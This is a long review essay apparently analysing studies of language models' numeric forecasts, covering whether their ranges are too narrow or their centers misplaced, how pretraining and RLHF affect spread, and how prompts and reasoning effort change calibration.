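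Merrill and colleagues scored the measles forecasts at nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the actual outcomes. At 16 weeks, more capable models had better Brier scores at every threshold, with correlations between +0.28 and +0.55. Their worse CRPS therefore probably comes from the region above the highest threshold, where few outcomes fall but some forecasts extend very far.

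Both scores are correct. A hospital that only needs to know whether cases will exceed its 300 beds should prefer the more capable models. But if the hospital plans to buy enough supplies for the 90th percentile, an occasional forecast of a million cases is a serious problem.

### Does the model need to know what the numbers are?

A list of rising numbers gives no reason to expect a collapse. Someone who knows the numbers are COVID-19 cases can expect the wave to peak. Naming the disease removed the reversal in the COVID-19 data, but naming hyperinflation didn't help with the hyperinflation data.

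The models could recall the history. Merrill and colleagues asked four of them what was happening to each country's economy during the 12 hyperinflation episodes, and 46 of the 48 answers identified the crisis. The other two were about Indonesia in 1993–97 and accurately described the boom before its currency collapsed. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest model, identified all 12.

But this knowledge didn't reliably affect the forecasts. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, it wrote that a currency reform could stabilize them but still forecast that the trend would continue. Its median was about seven million times the outcome. An explicit hint that the regime might change worsened calibration on the hyperinflation series.

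Naming measles weakened the link between capability and poor CRPS, but Lee and colleagues found that it didn't correct the upper quantiles. At 20 weeks, actual cases were above the stated 75th percentile 85.5% of the time without the label and 91.8% with it. Both figures should be at most 25%. These averages come from a small matched subset of the series, so they are only a rough guide to the label's effect. The word "measles" may make models expect a decline, which would prevent some huge overshoots but lower forecasts that were already too low.

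Detailed information may help more than a name. Lee and colleagues also asked 24 models to forecast four simulated epidemics from a report that gave the disease parameters. More capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.75, even though these epidemics also grew quickly and then ran out of people to infect. However, the forecasts covered only 40 days, and each epidemic had a population of just 5,000, which puts an obvious ceiling on infections.

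### Are the upper bounds actually too high?

Merrill and colleagues' appendix on calibration complicates their account, because the models' upper bounds were usually too low. At the longest horizon in the game, on the four quantities that often fall, only 61% of outcomes were below the stated 90th percentile, averaged over the models. For measles at 16 weeks, the share was 21%. More capable models tended to come closer to 90%, and the correlation between capability and that share was +0.53 in the game and +0.54 for measles.

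The more capable models' 90th percentiles scored worse even though the share of outcomes below them was closer to 90%, so these models must have raised some of the bounds far too much. Raising all of them by the same small amount reduces the average pinball loss as long as fewer than 90% of outcomes are below them.

A few very large overshoots would be enough to make a model's upper end score badly on average. In a set of 100 questions, the outcome might be 100 on 60 of them, 300 on 30 and 400 on 10. One model always gives 200 as its 90th percentile, so only 60% of outcomes fall below it, and its average pinball loss is 51. A second model always gives 300, which is the correct 90th percentile here, and its average loss is 21. If the second model instead answers one million on one of the questions with an outcome of 100, its average loss rises to about 1,021. That is about 20 times the first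 model's loss, even though the second model has a lower average loss on the other 99 questions.

Something like this probably happened with measles. At 16 weeks, the three Mistral models had an average CRPS of roughly 390 to 420 cases, while several others, including o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3, averaged over 100,000. With 1,339 series, a single answer that was 134 million cases too high at every quantile, close to the country's population at the time, would add about 100,000 to the average. The rank correlation limits how much one extreme model can affect the result, but each model's rank still comes from an average that one extreme answer can dominate. The measles correlation also depends heavily on the Mistral models, and weakens from −0.40 to −0.20 without them.

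This objection applies less to the game. In the first paper on the benchmark, from June 2026, Lee and colleagues report average CRPS for nine models, with scores divided by a typical range for each quantity. The worst model's average was only about twice the best model's, so errors by a factor of millions can't have been common. Medians or trimmed averages of the per-question scores would show how much the largest errors matter in each dataset.

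### The median moves too

The appendix describes the upper tail rising while the lower tail stays in place. The widths only partly support this. In the game, more capable models left a larger gap between the median and the 90th percentile (a correlation of +0.75), but also between the 10th percentile and the median (+0.70). If the 10th percentile stays in place while the gap above it grows, the median must also rise. These correlations don't measure how much each gap grew, so the upper one may have grown much more. The asymmetry is clearer for measles, where the correlation is +0.47 for the gap above the median and +0.32 for the gap below it, and the second correlation isn't statistically significant.

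The Brazilian forecast is an extreme case of a misplaced median. Unless its 10th percentile was millions of times smaller than its median, the entire range was too high, and lowering only the 90th percentile wouldn't have corrected it.

A flat result for the 10th percentile means that more and less capable models do about equally well at the lower end, not that they get it right. Lee and colleagues report that the share of treasury outcomes below the stated 10th percentile, which should be 10%, rises to about 50% at the two longest horizons. The lower bounds on treasury are therefore far too high, and so are the medians.

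The measles forecasts have the opposite problem. At 16 weeks, only 10% of outcomes were below the stated median, and only 21% were below the stated 90th percentile. If errors were normal, this would mean that the centers were 1.28 standard deviations too low and that the upper half of the range was 0.37 times as wide as it should have been. The typical measles forecast was therefore too low and too narrow, though a few were absurdly high.

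### A redesigned game gives the opposite result

In November, Lee and colleagues tested 24 models, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on a redesigned version of the game. It used eight games and scored each question against 1,000 replays instead of a single outcome. This time, more capable models made better numeric forecasts. The correlation was +0.59 across all horizons combined and positive at each one.

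The upper quantiles were again too low. At 150 turns ahead, outcomes were above the stated 75th percentile 55.8% of the time, averaged over the models. Eight of the nine kinds of question had this problem. The exception was the number of world wonders built, where only 8.2% of outcomes were above the 75th percentile.

This looks more like a fault in the centers than in one end of the range. Most of the quantities grow strongly after turn 60, and a simple forecast that added the changes seen in other games to the current value had about a sixth of the best model's excess error. The comparison isn't entirely fair because the models hadn't seen those other games, but it suggests the models expected too little growth.

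The redesign changed several things at once, so it is hard to say why the correlation changed sign. The new numeric questions end at turn 210 instead of 270, but the correlation in the original test was already −0.36 at turn 210, so the shorter horizon alone doesn't explain the change. The new questions also leave out the treasury, which collapsed most often and showed the strongest reversal in the original game. Running the new models on the old treasury questions would show how much of the difference comes from that omission.

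## What do pretraining and post-training each do to center and spread?

More capable models usually differ from weaker ones in size, pretraining data and post-training, so a correlation between capability and an error can't show which stage of training causes the error. A better comparison is between a base model and the instruction-tuned model its developer made from it. Several teams have made this comparison, but they measured how much a model's sampled answers vary or how much probability it gives an answer, not the width of the ranges it writes. The training objectives give some idea of what to expect from each stage.

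### What next-token prediction rewards

During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. This loss is a proper score, meaning its expected value is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies. Suppose a certain kind of sentence continues with a 5 in 70% of cases and a 6 in the other 30%. A model that assigns 70% to the 5 has an average loss of 0.61. Assigning 90% raises the average loss to 0.76, and assigning 50% raises it to 0.69.

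The losses for a number's tokens add up to minus the logarithm of the whole number's probability, so the same reasoning applies to the number as a whole. If a well-trained base model completes the sentence "The patient weighed" many times, its answers should have about the same center and spread as the weights in similar texts. For normal distributions, halving the predicted spread raises the expected loss by 0.81 and moving the predicted center by one standard deviation raises it by 0.5, whereas the CRPS penalizes the shifted center more than the halved spread.

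Ignorance is only one cause of this spread. If a model can't recall the length of a bridge, it does best by spreading its probability over the lengths of similar bridges. But the patients in the example would differ in weight however much medicine the model had learned. A narrow spread can also be centered on a wrong value. If thousands of web pages repeat the same outdated population figure, a base model should produce that figure nearly every time.

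Next-token prediction guarantees even less about the ranges a model writes out. In a sentence such as "I'm 90% sure it's between 40 and 60", the loss depends on how well the model predicts the bounds the writer chose, not on whether they contained the truth. Yaniv and Foster's students gave ranges that were far too narrow, and a model that learned perfectly from such people would do the same.

### What preference training rewards

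In RLHF, developers train a reward model on human ratings and use it to score the language model's replies. They then train the language model to increase its average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the language model as it was before RLHF. The penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(new probability / reference probability) over the new model's replies.

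At the optimum, moving a little probability from one reply to another can't improve the total. The quantity reward − β·ln(new probability / reference probability) must therefore be equal for all replies, and rearranging it gives:

new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(reward / β)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this standard result in a few lines. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that the same formula is called the Boltzmann distribution in physics.

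To see what this does to numbers, suppose the reference model's sampled answers to a question are normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The reward for an answer x is −(x − c)²/(2τ²), which is highest at c = 60 and falls more gently when τ is larger. Then exp(reward / β) has the shape of a normal curve around 60 with variance βτ². Let this variance be 25.

Multiplying two normal curves adds their precisions, which are one over their variances. The new precision is 1/100 + 1/25 = 1/20, so the variance is 20 and the standard deviation falls from 10 to 4.5. The new mean is the average of 50 and 60 weighted by precision, which is 58, or 80% of the way to c. With half the β, the mean would move 89% of the way and the standard deviation would fall to 3.3.

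Before training, the middle 90% of sampled answers ran from 33.6 to 66.4, and afterwards it ran from 50.6 to 65.4. Training raised the center and narrowed the spread, but someone who compared only the bounds might conclude that it had raised the lower one and left the upper one almost unchanged.

The slope of the reward moves the center of the answers, and its curvature changes their spread. If the reward rose linearly with the number, the mean would go up and the standard deviation would stay at 10. If the reward peaked at 50, where the answers were already centered, the mean would stay at 50 and the standard deviation would still fall to 4.5.

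The loss of spread isn't necessarily a fault. If the true answer is 60, the center's error has fallen from 10 to 2, and the narrower range still contains the truth. But if the raters had no extra knowledge and the truth varies around 50 with a standard deviation of 10, as the reference model's answers did, the middle 90% of the new answers would contain the truth only 41% of the time.

This calculation applies to sampled answers. When a model writes a range, the whole range is the reply, and the reward depends on how raters or the reward model score it. Raters may prefer narrow ranges. In the United Nations experiment described earlier, 90% of people preferred a narrow range that missed the truth to a wide one that contained it. The usual method of fitting a reward model would turn that preference into a reward difference of ln 9, or 2.2. If a reference model wrote each range half the time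 and β were 0.5, the optimal model would write the narrow one 99% of the time. Raters of chatbots may behave differently, but if they share this preference, nothing in the objective would correct it.

### Why training may narrow answers further

The formula describes the best possible distribution, which real training may not reach. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards of 1 for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one. Under the formula, valid answers keep their relative probabilities from the reference model. But the paper predicts that if the network can't represent that distribution and β is small, training will tend to concentrate probability on very few valid answers, because doing so also earns nearly the full reward.

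Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to the objective itself, which is to maximize average reward. In their idealized model, the push on each answer equals its current probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, and a wrong answer has 0.3. With rewards of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the average reward is 0.7, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.3. The pushes are 0.12 and 0.09, so the more common answer's lead grows even though the two are equally good.

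This push weakens as the wrong answer disappears, because both advantages shrink towards zero. A KL penalty also opposes the pressure to collapse, but Sinha and colleagues argue that it does so without removing that pressure and needs careful tuning. The remaining spread therefore depends on β and the length of training. For numeric answers, both papers suggest that spread could fall by more than the formula predicts.

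### Confidence in a single answer

The oldest evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, where a tester can read the probability a model gives to each option. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report plotted these probabilities against how often the answers were right. The pretrained model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but the match was clearly worse after post-training. Later that year, *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* described it as established that large pretrained models are well calibrated on such tests and their post-trained versions are overconfident.

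*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) repeated the comparison with six newer pairs of base and tuned models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. It measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into ten bands of confidence. Averaged over the pairs, the error was 0.06 for the base models and 0.22 for the tuned models in their normal chat format. Most of the increase remained when the tuned models got the same plain text as the base models, so the chat format isn't the main cause.

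Accuracy also rose, from 68% to 73% on average. Post-training therefore improved the answers but made the confidence attached to them less reliable, which is a reason to score the two separately.

The same team also asked the models to state their confidence in each of the four options separately, as a percentage. The average calibration error was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the tuned ones in chat format. A model that answered 100% for every option would have an error of 0.75. The base models were already poor at stating their confidence, even though their token probabilities on the same kind of question were well calibrated. We would expect this if next-token prediction calibrates token probabilities but not stated percentages. However, some of the gap may come from the format, because the token probabilities must add up to 100% across the four options and the separately stated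 percentages needn't.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues mention two explanations from earlier work. Reward models often give confident replies higher scores, whether or not they are correct, and language models may imitate how people express uncertainty. The imitation could begin in pretraining, while reward models are used only after it.

The size of the effect varies. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured an increase from 0.07 to 0.17 on exam questions, while *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports one from 0.018 to 0.262 on factual queries. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) also compares matched pairs and finds that confidence rises after tuning but calibration doesn't change uniformly. An underconfident model could even benefit from becoming more confident.

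These results are only indirect evidence about numeric ranges. A wrong multiple-choice answer is neither too high nor too low, so the results can't show whether the center has shifted.

### Sampling from a requested distribution

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting vs. Acting* that RLHF models concentrate their probability on fewer tokens than base models do when continuing their own text. The most probable next token had an average probability of nearly 0.9 for the RLHF models and well below 0.7 for the base models. RLHF models were also worse at predicting text by other authors, including chat transcripts, but on text written by people their probabilities were about as spread out as the base models'. The concentration is therefore strongest when a tuned model writes its own text, as it does when answering a question.

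Ordinary text has no known correct spread, so other teams have specified distributions and asked models to sample from them. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) used five such distributions, including a fair coin, a 70/30 choice and a uniform choice from 1 to 5. They asked each model 200 times and measured the total variation distance between its answers and the target, which is the share of probability that would have to move for the two to match. With 200 answers, a perfect sampler's distance would average about 0.04 by chance.

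The base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B had average distances of 0.19 to 0.20 from the target, so they weren't good samplers either. After post-training, the averages rose to 0.34, 0.45 and 0.54. But on the 70/30 choice, post-training reduced Llama's distance from 0.15 to 0.02.

Mistral's developers describe its post-training as supervised fine-tuning without RLHF, so preference training can't be the only cause. Supervised fine-tuning applies the pretraining loss to example replies. That loss still rewards matching the spread of the text, but carefully chosen replies may vary much less than text from the web. If the examples give one good answer to each question, a model that learns them perfectly will give that answer every time.

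For the OLMo-2 model, whose developers released a version from each stage of training, Jang and colleagues could follow the change step by step.

| Version of OLMo-2 | What the stage trains on | Average distance from target |
|---|---|---|
| Base | General text | 0.236 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Example replies | 0.321 |
| After direct preference optimization | Pairs of better and worse replies | 0.411 |
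| After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Answers that a program can check | 0.442 |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for about two-fifths of the total rise. But each stage starts from the result of the one before, so the table can't show whether later stages, such as preference training, would add more or less if applied directly to a base model.

Extra pretraining alone didn't have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder is the base Qwen2.5 model with trillions more tokens of pretraining and no instruction tuning. Its distance was 0.168, slightly below the base model's 0.203, while the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 reached 0.540.

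Jang and colleagues also varied the strength of tuning by adding different multiples of the weight difference between the base and tuned models to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the distance rose from 0.198 with none of the weight difference to 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with 1.25 times it. The probability of the most common answer rose from 0.59 to 0.95. Since the prompt stayed the same, only the change in weights can explain the rise.

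Total variation distance doesn't separate center from spread. If the target is a uniform choice from 1 to 5, a model that always answers 3 and a model that always answers 1 both have a distance of 0.8. Neither has any spread, but only the first has the right center. A loss of spread can also move the center. When Jang and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose option 1 half the time and option 5 half the time, it chose option 1 in all 200 calls. If the options were treated as numbers, its average would be 1 instead of 3, and its standard deviation would be 0 instead of 2.

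*UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026), a larger test, found faults in both spread and center. It set models 448 problems, such as drawing a number from a Poisson distribution with a given mean, and checked whether 100 answers could plausibly have come from the right distribution. No model passed more than 40% of the problems. GPT-5.4 passed about 15% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 5%. Some models kept giving one reasonable value, while others missed the distribution altogether. On one Poisson problem, nearly all of OLMo-3 7B's answers were close to zero, although the correct distribution extended well beyond 20. These scores don't show how much of the failure comes from post-training.

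### Picking a random number

Counting sampled answers adds noise, and sampling software may leave out unlikely tokens. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, avoided both problems by calculating the probability of every possible answer to a prompt asking for a random integer between 1 and N. For each integer, Ansari multiplied the probabilities of its tokens by the probability that the model would then stop, because a 1 could otherwise be the start of 17.

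In all 15 pairs of open-weight models, the tuned version was further from uniform than the base version. For N = 30, OLMo-2 7B's distance from uniform rose from 0.063 to 0.520. For Google's Gemma 3 4B, it rose from 0.135 to 0.966, almost the largest distance possible, because the tuned model answered 17 with a probability that rounds to 1.000. Removing unlikely tokens, as chatbots often do when sampling, changed the distributions by a median of only 0.035, so the concentration comes from the models' own probabilities.

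Tuning also changed which number was most likely, and the base model's most likely number didn't predict the tuned model's. It went from 25 to 14 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 30 to 15 for Gemma 3 1B. But the most likely number is a poor measure of the center when the distribution is close to uniform. In the base Llama model, that number had a probability of only 0.045, compared with 0.033 for a uniform choice.

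On a numeric scale, the loss of spread was often much larger than the change in center. A uniform choice from 1 to 30 has a mean of 15.5 and a standard deviation of 8.7. Five of the tuned models gave the same number more than 95% of the time, and for each, that number was 15 or 17. Their centers were therefore within about 0.2 standard deviations of the uniform mean, but they had almost no spread.

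Tuning reduced how often models chose the extremes, 1 and N, more than it did for other numbers. Base models already chose them at only 30% to 60% of the average rate for the numbers between them, and tuned models almost never chose them. If the same habit affected sampled forecasts, the outer quantiles would be too close to the middle. But picking a random number is an unusual task that involves no uncertainty about a fact. For example, tuned models avoided round numbers, which suggests that they produce what looks random to people.

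The base and tuned models also got different prompts. Ansari showed the base models two examples of such a request, answered with different numbers, and gave the tuned models the request in chat format with the reply already begun as "Answer:". Both prompts made the models give a number immediately, but the two varied examples may have encouraged variety in the base models.

### Continuing a series of numbers

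Merrill and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, on forecasts, where both the center and the spread can be wrong. Each model received the start of 100 new epidemics, simulated as before, and continued each series ten times. Another 100 series grew in a straight line and had no crash.

Their main tests asked for five percentiles, but base models don't reliably produce answers in that format. Here the ten continuations served as the forecast, and the CRPS was calculated directly from them, without using a stated spread.

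| Series, 210 days ahead | Model size | Median CRPS, base | Median CRPS, tuned | Share of series where tuning made CRPS at least 10 times worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemics | 70B | 190 | 230 | 41% |
| Epidemics | 405B | 680 | 23,000 | 63% |
| Straight lines | 70B | 5.3 | 6.4 | 0% |
| Straight lines | 405B | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0% |

Post-training made the epidemic forecasts much worse and left the straight-line forecasts almost unchanged. The damage appeared at longer horizons, and at 16 days ahead no epidemic forecast was ten times worse after post-training. The larger model had a higher median CRPS than the smaller one even before post-training.

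Merrill and colleagues describe the damage from tuning as a tail effect at 70B that spreads to the central tendency at 405B. Both terms refer to the distribution of scores across the 100 series, not to the quantiles of individual forecasts. At 70B, the median score hardly changed, but scores on a large minority of series became far worse. At 405B, the median score became far worse too. Neither result shows which part of an individual forecast was wrong.

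The CRPS can't settle this, because a few extremely high continuations can make it huge. Suppose eight of the ten continuations end near the true value and two end at 10 billion. The median is still accurate, but the CRPS is at least 200 million. If all ten end at 10 billion, the median is wrong too, and the CRPS is about 10 billion. The tuned 405B model's average CRPS was about 10^16 even after removing the most extreme series, although the largest simulated population was one million. Some of its continuations must have been far too high, but we can't tell how many from the CRPS.

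The medians and quantiles of the ten continuations would be more informative. Tuning may have reduced the spread and moved the center in the same step. If some of a base model's continuations keep growing and others level off, a tuned model that concentrates on the more likely pattern might nearly always continue the growth. Its forecasts would then vary less from one run to the next, and their median would be too high. The straight-line series do not have two such different possible futures, which would explain why tuning changed their forecasts so little.

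Merrill and colleagues lowered the temperature to 0.8, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and excluded tokens outside the top 90% of probability. Even a base model with perfectly calibrated probabilities would produce too little spread under these settings. The base results therefore don't show what pretraining alone achieves, which complicates the comparison with theory. The comparison between base and tuned models is still fair in that both had the same settings.

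An earlier result is consistent with this. According to Merrill and colleagues, a 2023 study by Gruver and others found that the chat version of Llama 2 had a worse CRPS than the base model on a collection of time series. That study also doesn't show whether the worse score came from the centers or the spread.

### Models trained only on time series

*Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested five forecasting models pretrained on large collections of time series, including Google's TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos-Bolt. These models never learn to write text. They output quantiles directly, and training compares those quantiles with what the series did next, so the models don't learn by copying the bounds that people write.

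Adler and colleagues used these models to forecast six kinds of data, such as daily shopping sales, glucose readings and monthly patent counts. For the nine quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9, they compared each quantile's level with the share of outcomes that fell below the forecast value. The average gap was usually close to 0.05 or less, except on patent counts, where both the models and the conventional methods they were compared with had large gaps.

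A gap of 0.05 isn't negligible. With normal errors, it could come from ranges about a quarter too narrow, or from otherwise correct forecasts shifted by 0.16 standard deviations. Adler and colleagues therefore also measured whether ranges contained the outcome too often or too rarely. They found no systematic overconfidence or underconfidence, whereas in the tests of language models' stated ranges, coverage was nearly always too low.

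This shows that large pretrained networks can produce ranges of roughly the right width when they are trained by scoring their quantiles against outcomes. It doesn't show that post-training causes language models' narrow ranges. The time-series models have no post-training, but they also don't express ranges in words, and they forecast from a long record of the same quantity. A language model asked about the personality traits of Germans isn't given such a record.

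### What about stated ranges?

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of RLHF on the width of stated ranges. Jang and colleagues and Ansari measured sampled answers, and Merrill and colleagues measured continuations of a series. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured stated confidence, but as a percentage for a given answer. The tuned Llama models also differ from their base models by more than RLHF, because Meta's post-training includes supervised fine-tuning, safety training and training on answer formats.

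The main practical obstacle is getting models to answer in the required format. Even some small tuned models have trouble stating percentiles. When Merrill and colleagues asked the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to forecast COVID-19 cases, it gave usable percentiles for only 31 of 60 countries. Small models often described how they would make a forecast but never gave one. If a base model answered only the easier questions, its ranges would look better than they are, and tuning would look more harmful than it was.

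Plain text with a few worked examples could help a base model give a lower bound, a median and an upper bound, but the widths in those examples might influence the widths it gives. A tester could vary the example widths and give the same set of prompts to each released version of OLMo-2. Comparing the average signed error of the medians and the width ratio across versions would then show how each stage changed the center and the width.

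Until someone does this, a loss of sampled spread is weak evidence that stated ranges have narrowed, because one can happen without the other. GPT-4o gave the same answer in all 200 calls when Jang and colleagues asked it to sample from a 70/30 split, but it stated the split correctly when they asked it to describe the distribution.

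## Do prompts and longer reasoning change the center or the width?

Users can't retrain a model, but they can reword the question, let the model reason for longer or give it documents to read. Several teams have tested whether these changes improve numeric ranges, and most report coverage. If a study also reports the interval score, the two figures together give some indication of whether the center or the width changed.

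### Naming the confidence level

Qin and Andriushchenko compared prompts that left the confidence level open with prompts that asked for 90%. With the 90% prompt, coverage rose from 68.2% to 75.3% for GPT-5.4 and from 67.0% to 73.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. Interval scores improved from 11.4 to 7.3 for GPT-5.4 and from 10.7 to 7.0 for Claude Opus 4.6.

If the errors were normally distributed and did not change, these gains in coverage mean that the ranges became about 15% wider. That much widening should have lowered the scores by only about 11%, but they fell by more than a third. Whatever the distribution of the errors, dividing the lower bound and multiplying the upper bound by the same factor on every question could produce GPT-5.4's improvement only if that factor were at least 2.6. A range of 100 to 150 would become roughly 40 to 390, and widening every range that much would probably have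 raised coverage by far more than seven points.

Naming the level probably also removed some very distant misses. If about 30 fewer answers per 1,000 questions missed by a factor of 1,000, that would be enough to explain GPT-5.4's better score. The models also chose their own news searches in each run, so their medians could have changed along with their ranges. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that models write narrower ranges when the prompt doesn't specify a level, which is plausible, but they don't report the widths.

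The comparison is also slightly biased against the open prompt, because the interval score penalizes misses as if the range were meant to contain the truth 90% of the time. The open prompt states no level, so a range that contains the truth 68% of the time isn't miscalibrated, and many people would mean something like that by a "plausible range".

The same prompt also addressed the model as a "calibrated forecasting assistant" and told it to use wide intervals if it found no relevant articles, but coverage still fell well short of 90%.

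### Reasoning effort

Many recent models have a setting for how much they reason before answering. Qin and Andriushchenko varied this setting for four models. The models received some background on each question but couldn't search.

| Model | Coverage at low, medium and high effort | Interval score at low, medium and high effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1%, 78.4%, 76.0% | 7.43, 6.97, 7.42 |
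| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4%, 69.7%, 72.6% | 7.45, 7.05, 6.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9%, 71.4%, 72.7% | 8.35, 8.12, 7.80 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1%, not available, 65.0% | 8.62, not available, 8.29 |

Only Opus gained clearly more coverage than chance would explain. If errors are normal and there is no shift, its seven-point gain could come from ranges 16% wider or errors 14% smaller. The wider ranges would lower the interval score by 11%, and the smaller errors would lower it by 24%. The score actually fell by 10%, so Opus seems to have widened its ranges rather than improved its centers. This evidence is only suggestive, because a few very large misses would make both expected drops smaller.

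Qin and Andriushchenko suggest that for models that already do well, such as GPT-5.1, extra reasoning tends to narrow the ranges without improving coverage. GPT-5.1's scores don't support this, since they were practically the same at low and high reasoning effort.

Hobor and colleagues measured width directly. Across nine reasoning models, the ranges became wider relative to the estimates as reasoning effort increased (p = 0.001). Coverage, or how often the ranges contained the true value, did not change significantly (p = 0.25), and neither did absolute error (p = 0.32). Taken at face value, these results mean that extra reasoning affected the width but not the center.

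One reason could be that the ranges started out so narrow. If a range contains the truth 20% of the time and errors are normally distributed, making it 20% wider raises its coverage only to 24%.

#### Unanswered questions

The models also didn't answer the same questions at each setting. They gave no usable answer to about a quarter of the questions at low effort, compared with a tenth at high effort. The gap was largest for DeepSeek-Reasoner, which at low effort usually used its entire 2,000-token limit on reasoning and answered only about 45 of the 400 questions. At high effort it answered all 400, and its median error rose from 5.9% to 24.2% of the true value, presumably because the 45 it answered at low effort were easy.

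Answering more hard questions at high effort could make a model's ranges look wider even if no range changed. Suppose a model always gives ranges of ±5% on easy questions and ±20% on hard ones. If it answers only easy questions at low effort and equal numbers of both at high effort, its average relative width rises from 10% to 25%. The added hard questions could also hide a real improvement in the centers when errors are pooled. Comparing only the questions that a model answered at every setting would remove the problem.

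More reasoning improved GPT-5.2's centers but not Opus 4.5's. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 71% at low effort to 39% at medium, even though it answered slightly more questions. At every effort setting, Opus 4.5 answered about 98% of the questions and had a median error of about 23%.

The two studies' results for Opus may be consistent. If more reasoning mainly makes Opus write wider ranges, its coverage should rise in the forecasting test while its median error stays the same in the other study.

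The tasks also differ in how reasoning can help. A forecaster with background text can reason from past figures and consider what might change. Someone who doesn't know how many Germans are extremely conscientious can't work it out by thinking longer, but might realize how little they know.

Epstein and colleagues propose, without testing it, that reasoning can also make a model overconfident. On a Fermi question, one run might give a range of 90 to 110 and another 190 to 210, each narrow because it relies on a single set of assumptions. More reasoning within a run could then narrow the range without making the center more reliable. Neither study found that ranges narrowed overall with higher effort, but that doesn't rule out the effect, because longer reasoning may also widen ranges by bringing up more ways the estimate could be wrong.

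### Step-by-step answers and self-review

Bahaj and colleagues tested the older method of asking for more reasoning in the prompt. When they told GPT-4o-mini to explain its answer step by step, its average coverage rose from 68.0% to 80.5% on MMLU, from 60.3% to 67.5% on the medical questions and from 18.3% to 20.2% on FinQA. GPT-3.5-turbo's coverage changed by about a point or less on each.

The gain for GPT-4o-mini looks more like better centers than better judgment of uncertainty. On MMLU, its coverage with step-by-step reasoning was 81.2% when the prompt asked for 60% ranges and 79.6% when it asked for 95% ranges. The 95% ranges came closer to their target, but the 60% ranges, which already contained the truth too often, moved further from theirs. Writing out the steps probably let the model calculate more of the answers correctly, which would improve the centers and raise coverage at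 every level. Bahaj and colleagues describe the effects of their prompts on range length as mixed, so wider ranges could also have contributed in some cases.

They also had GPT-4o-mini review three of its own earlier ranges for a question, which the prompt presented as answers from a group of people. The model had to choose the most likely range and then propose a better one.

| Questions | Original coverage | Range chosen on review | New range proposed on review |
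|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.0% | 67.5% | 58.9% |
| Medical | 60.3% | 60.6% | 51.0% |
| FinQA | 18.3% | 18.1% | 14.9% |

Choosing among the ranges made almost no difference, and the new ranges were worse on all three sets. The model may have taken "better" to mean "more precise" and narrowed the range, or it may have moved a good range towards bad ones. For example, if the three ranges were 4 to 4, 4 to 4 and 10 to 12, a compromise of 5 to 7 would miss a true answer of 4. We could tell these explanations apart using the average widths and median errors of the proposed ranges, but not using the published coverage figures.

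### Asking for the answer in another form

Renda and colleagues compared three formats using o4-mini and GPT-4o, in which the model gave either the parameters of a distribution directly, five percentiles from the 5th to the 95th, or a mean and a standard deviation. They examined the errors of the estimates separately from the stated standard deviations, so the comparison could in principle have detected a change in the center or the width. They found no consequential effect on performance from changing the format, the system prompt, GPT-4o's temperature or o4-mini's reasoning effort.

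The prompts for percentiles and for a mean with a standard deviation also told the model to list known facts, consider edge cases and reflect on what its spread implied. They included worked examples of suitable widths, such as a 90% range from $280,000 to $680,000 for an average home price. Neither this guidance nor the change in the numbers requested made a consequential difference, which is stronger evidence than if only the numbers requested had changed.

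The third format could itself have caused a shift. It defines the mean as the "most likely value", but the two differ when a distribution is skewed. One of the prompt's examples is a lognormal distribution with a mean of 250 and a standard deviation of 150. Its most likely value is about 158 and its median about 214. A model that followed the definition literally would produce means that were too low. The results suggest that this wasn't a serious problem.

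The comparison could have missed modest effects because it used only 178 statistics, many of them related. It also left out the most common format, a simple request for a lower and an upper bound. This omission matters because Soll and Klayman found that people's ranges depend considerably on how the question is asked.

Other prompting research on forecasts concerns probabilities. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes a prompt, based on Soll and Klayman's work, that asks for a prediction interval before the probability of an event. The paper evaluates only the probabilities.

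### More information

New information should change both the center and the width. Suppose a model's errors in forecasting silver deficits are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30 million ounces, so its 90% ranges should extend about 49 million on either side of the center. After it reads recent news, the standard deviation falls to 10 million, and the ranges should extend about 16 million. With these widths, coverage would be 90% before and after the news, even though the centers had become three times as accurate. If the model instead narrowed its ranges to ±12 million, coverage would fall to 77%, but the forecasts would still be much more useful than before.

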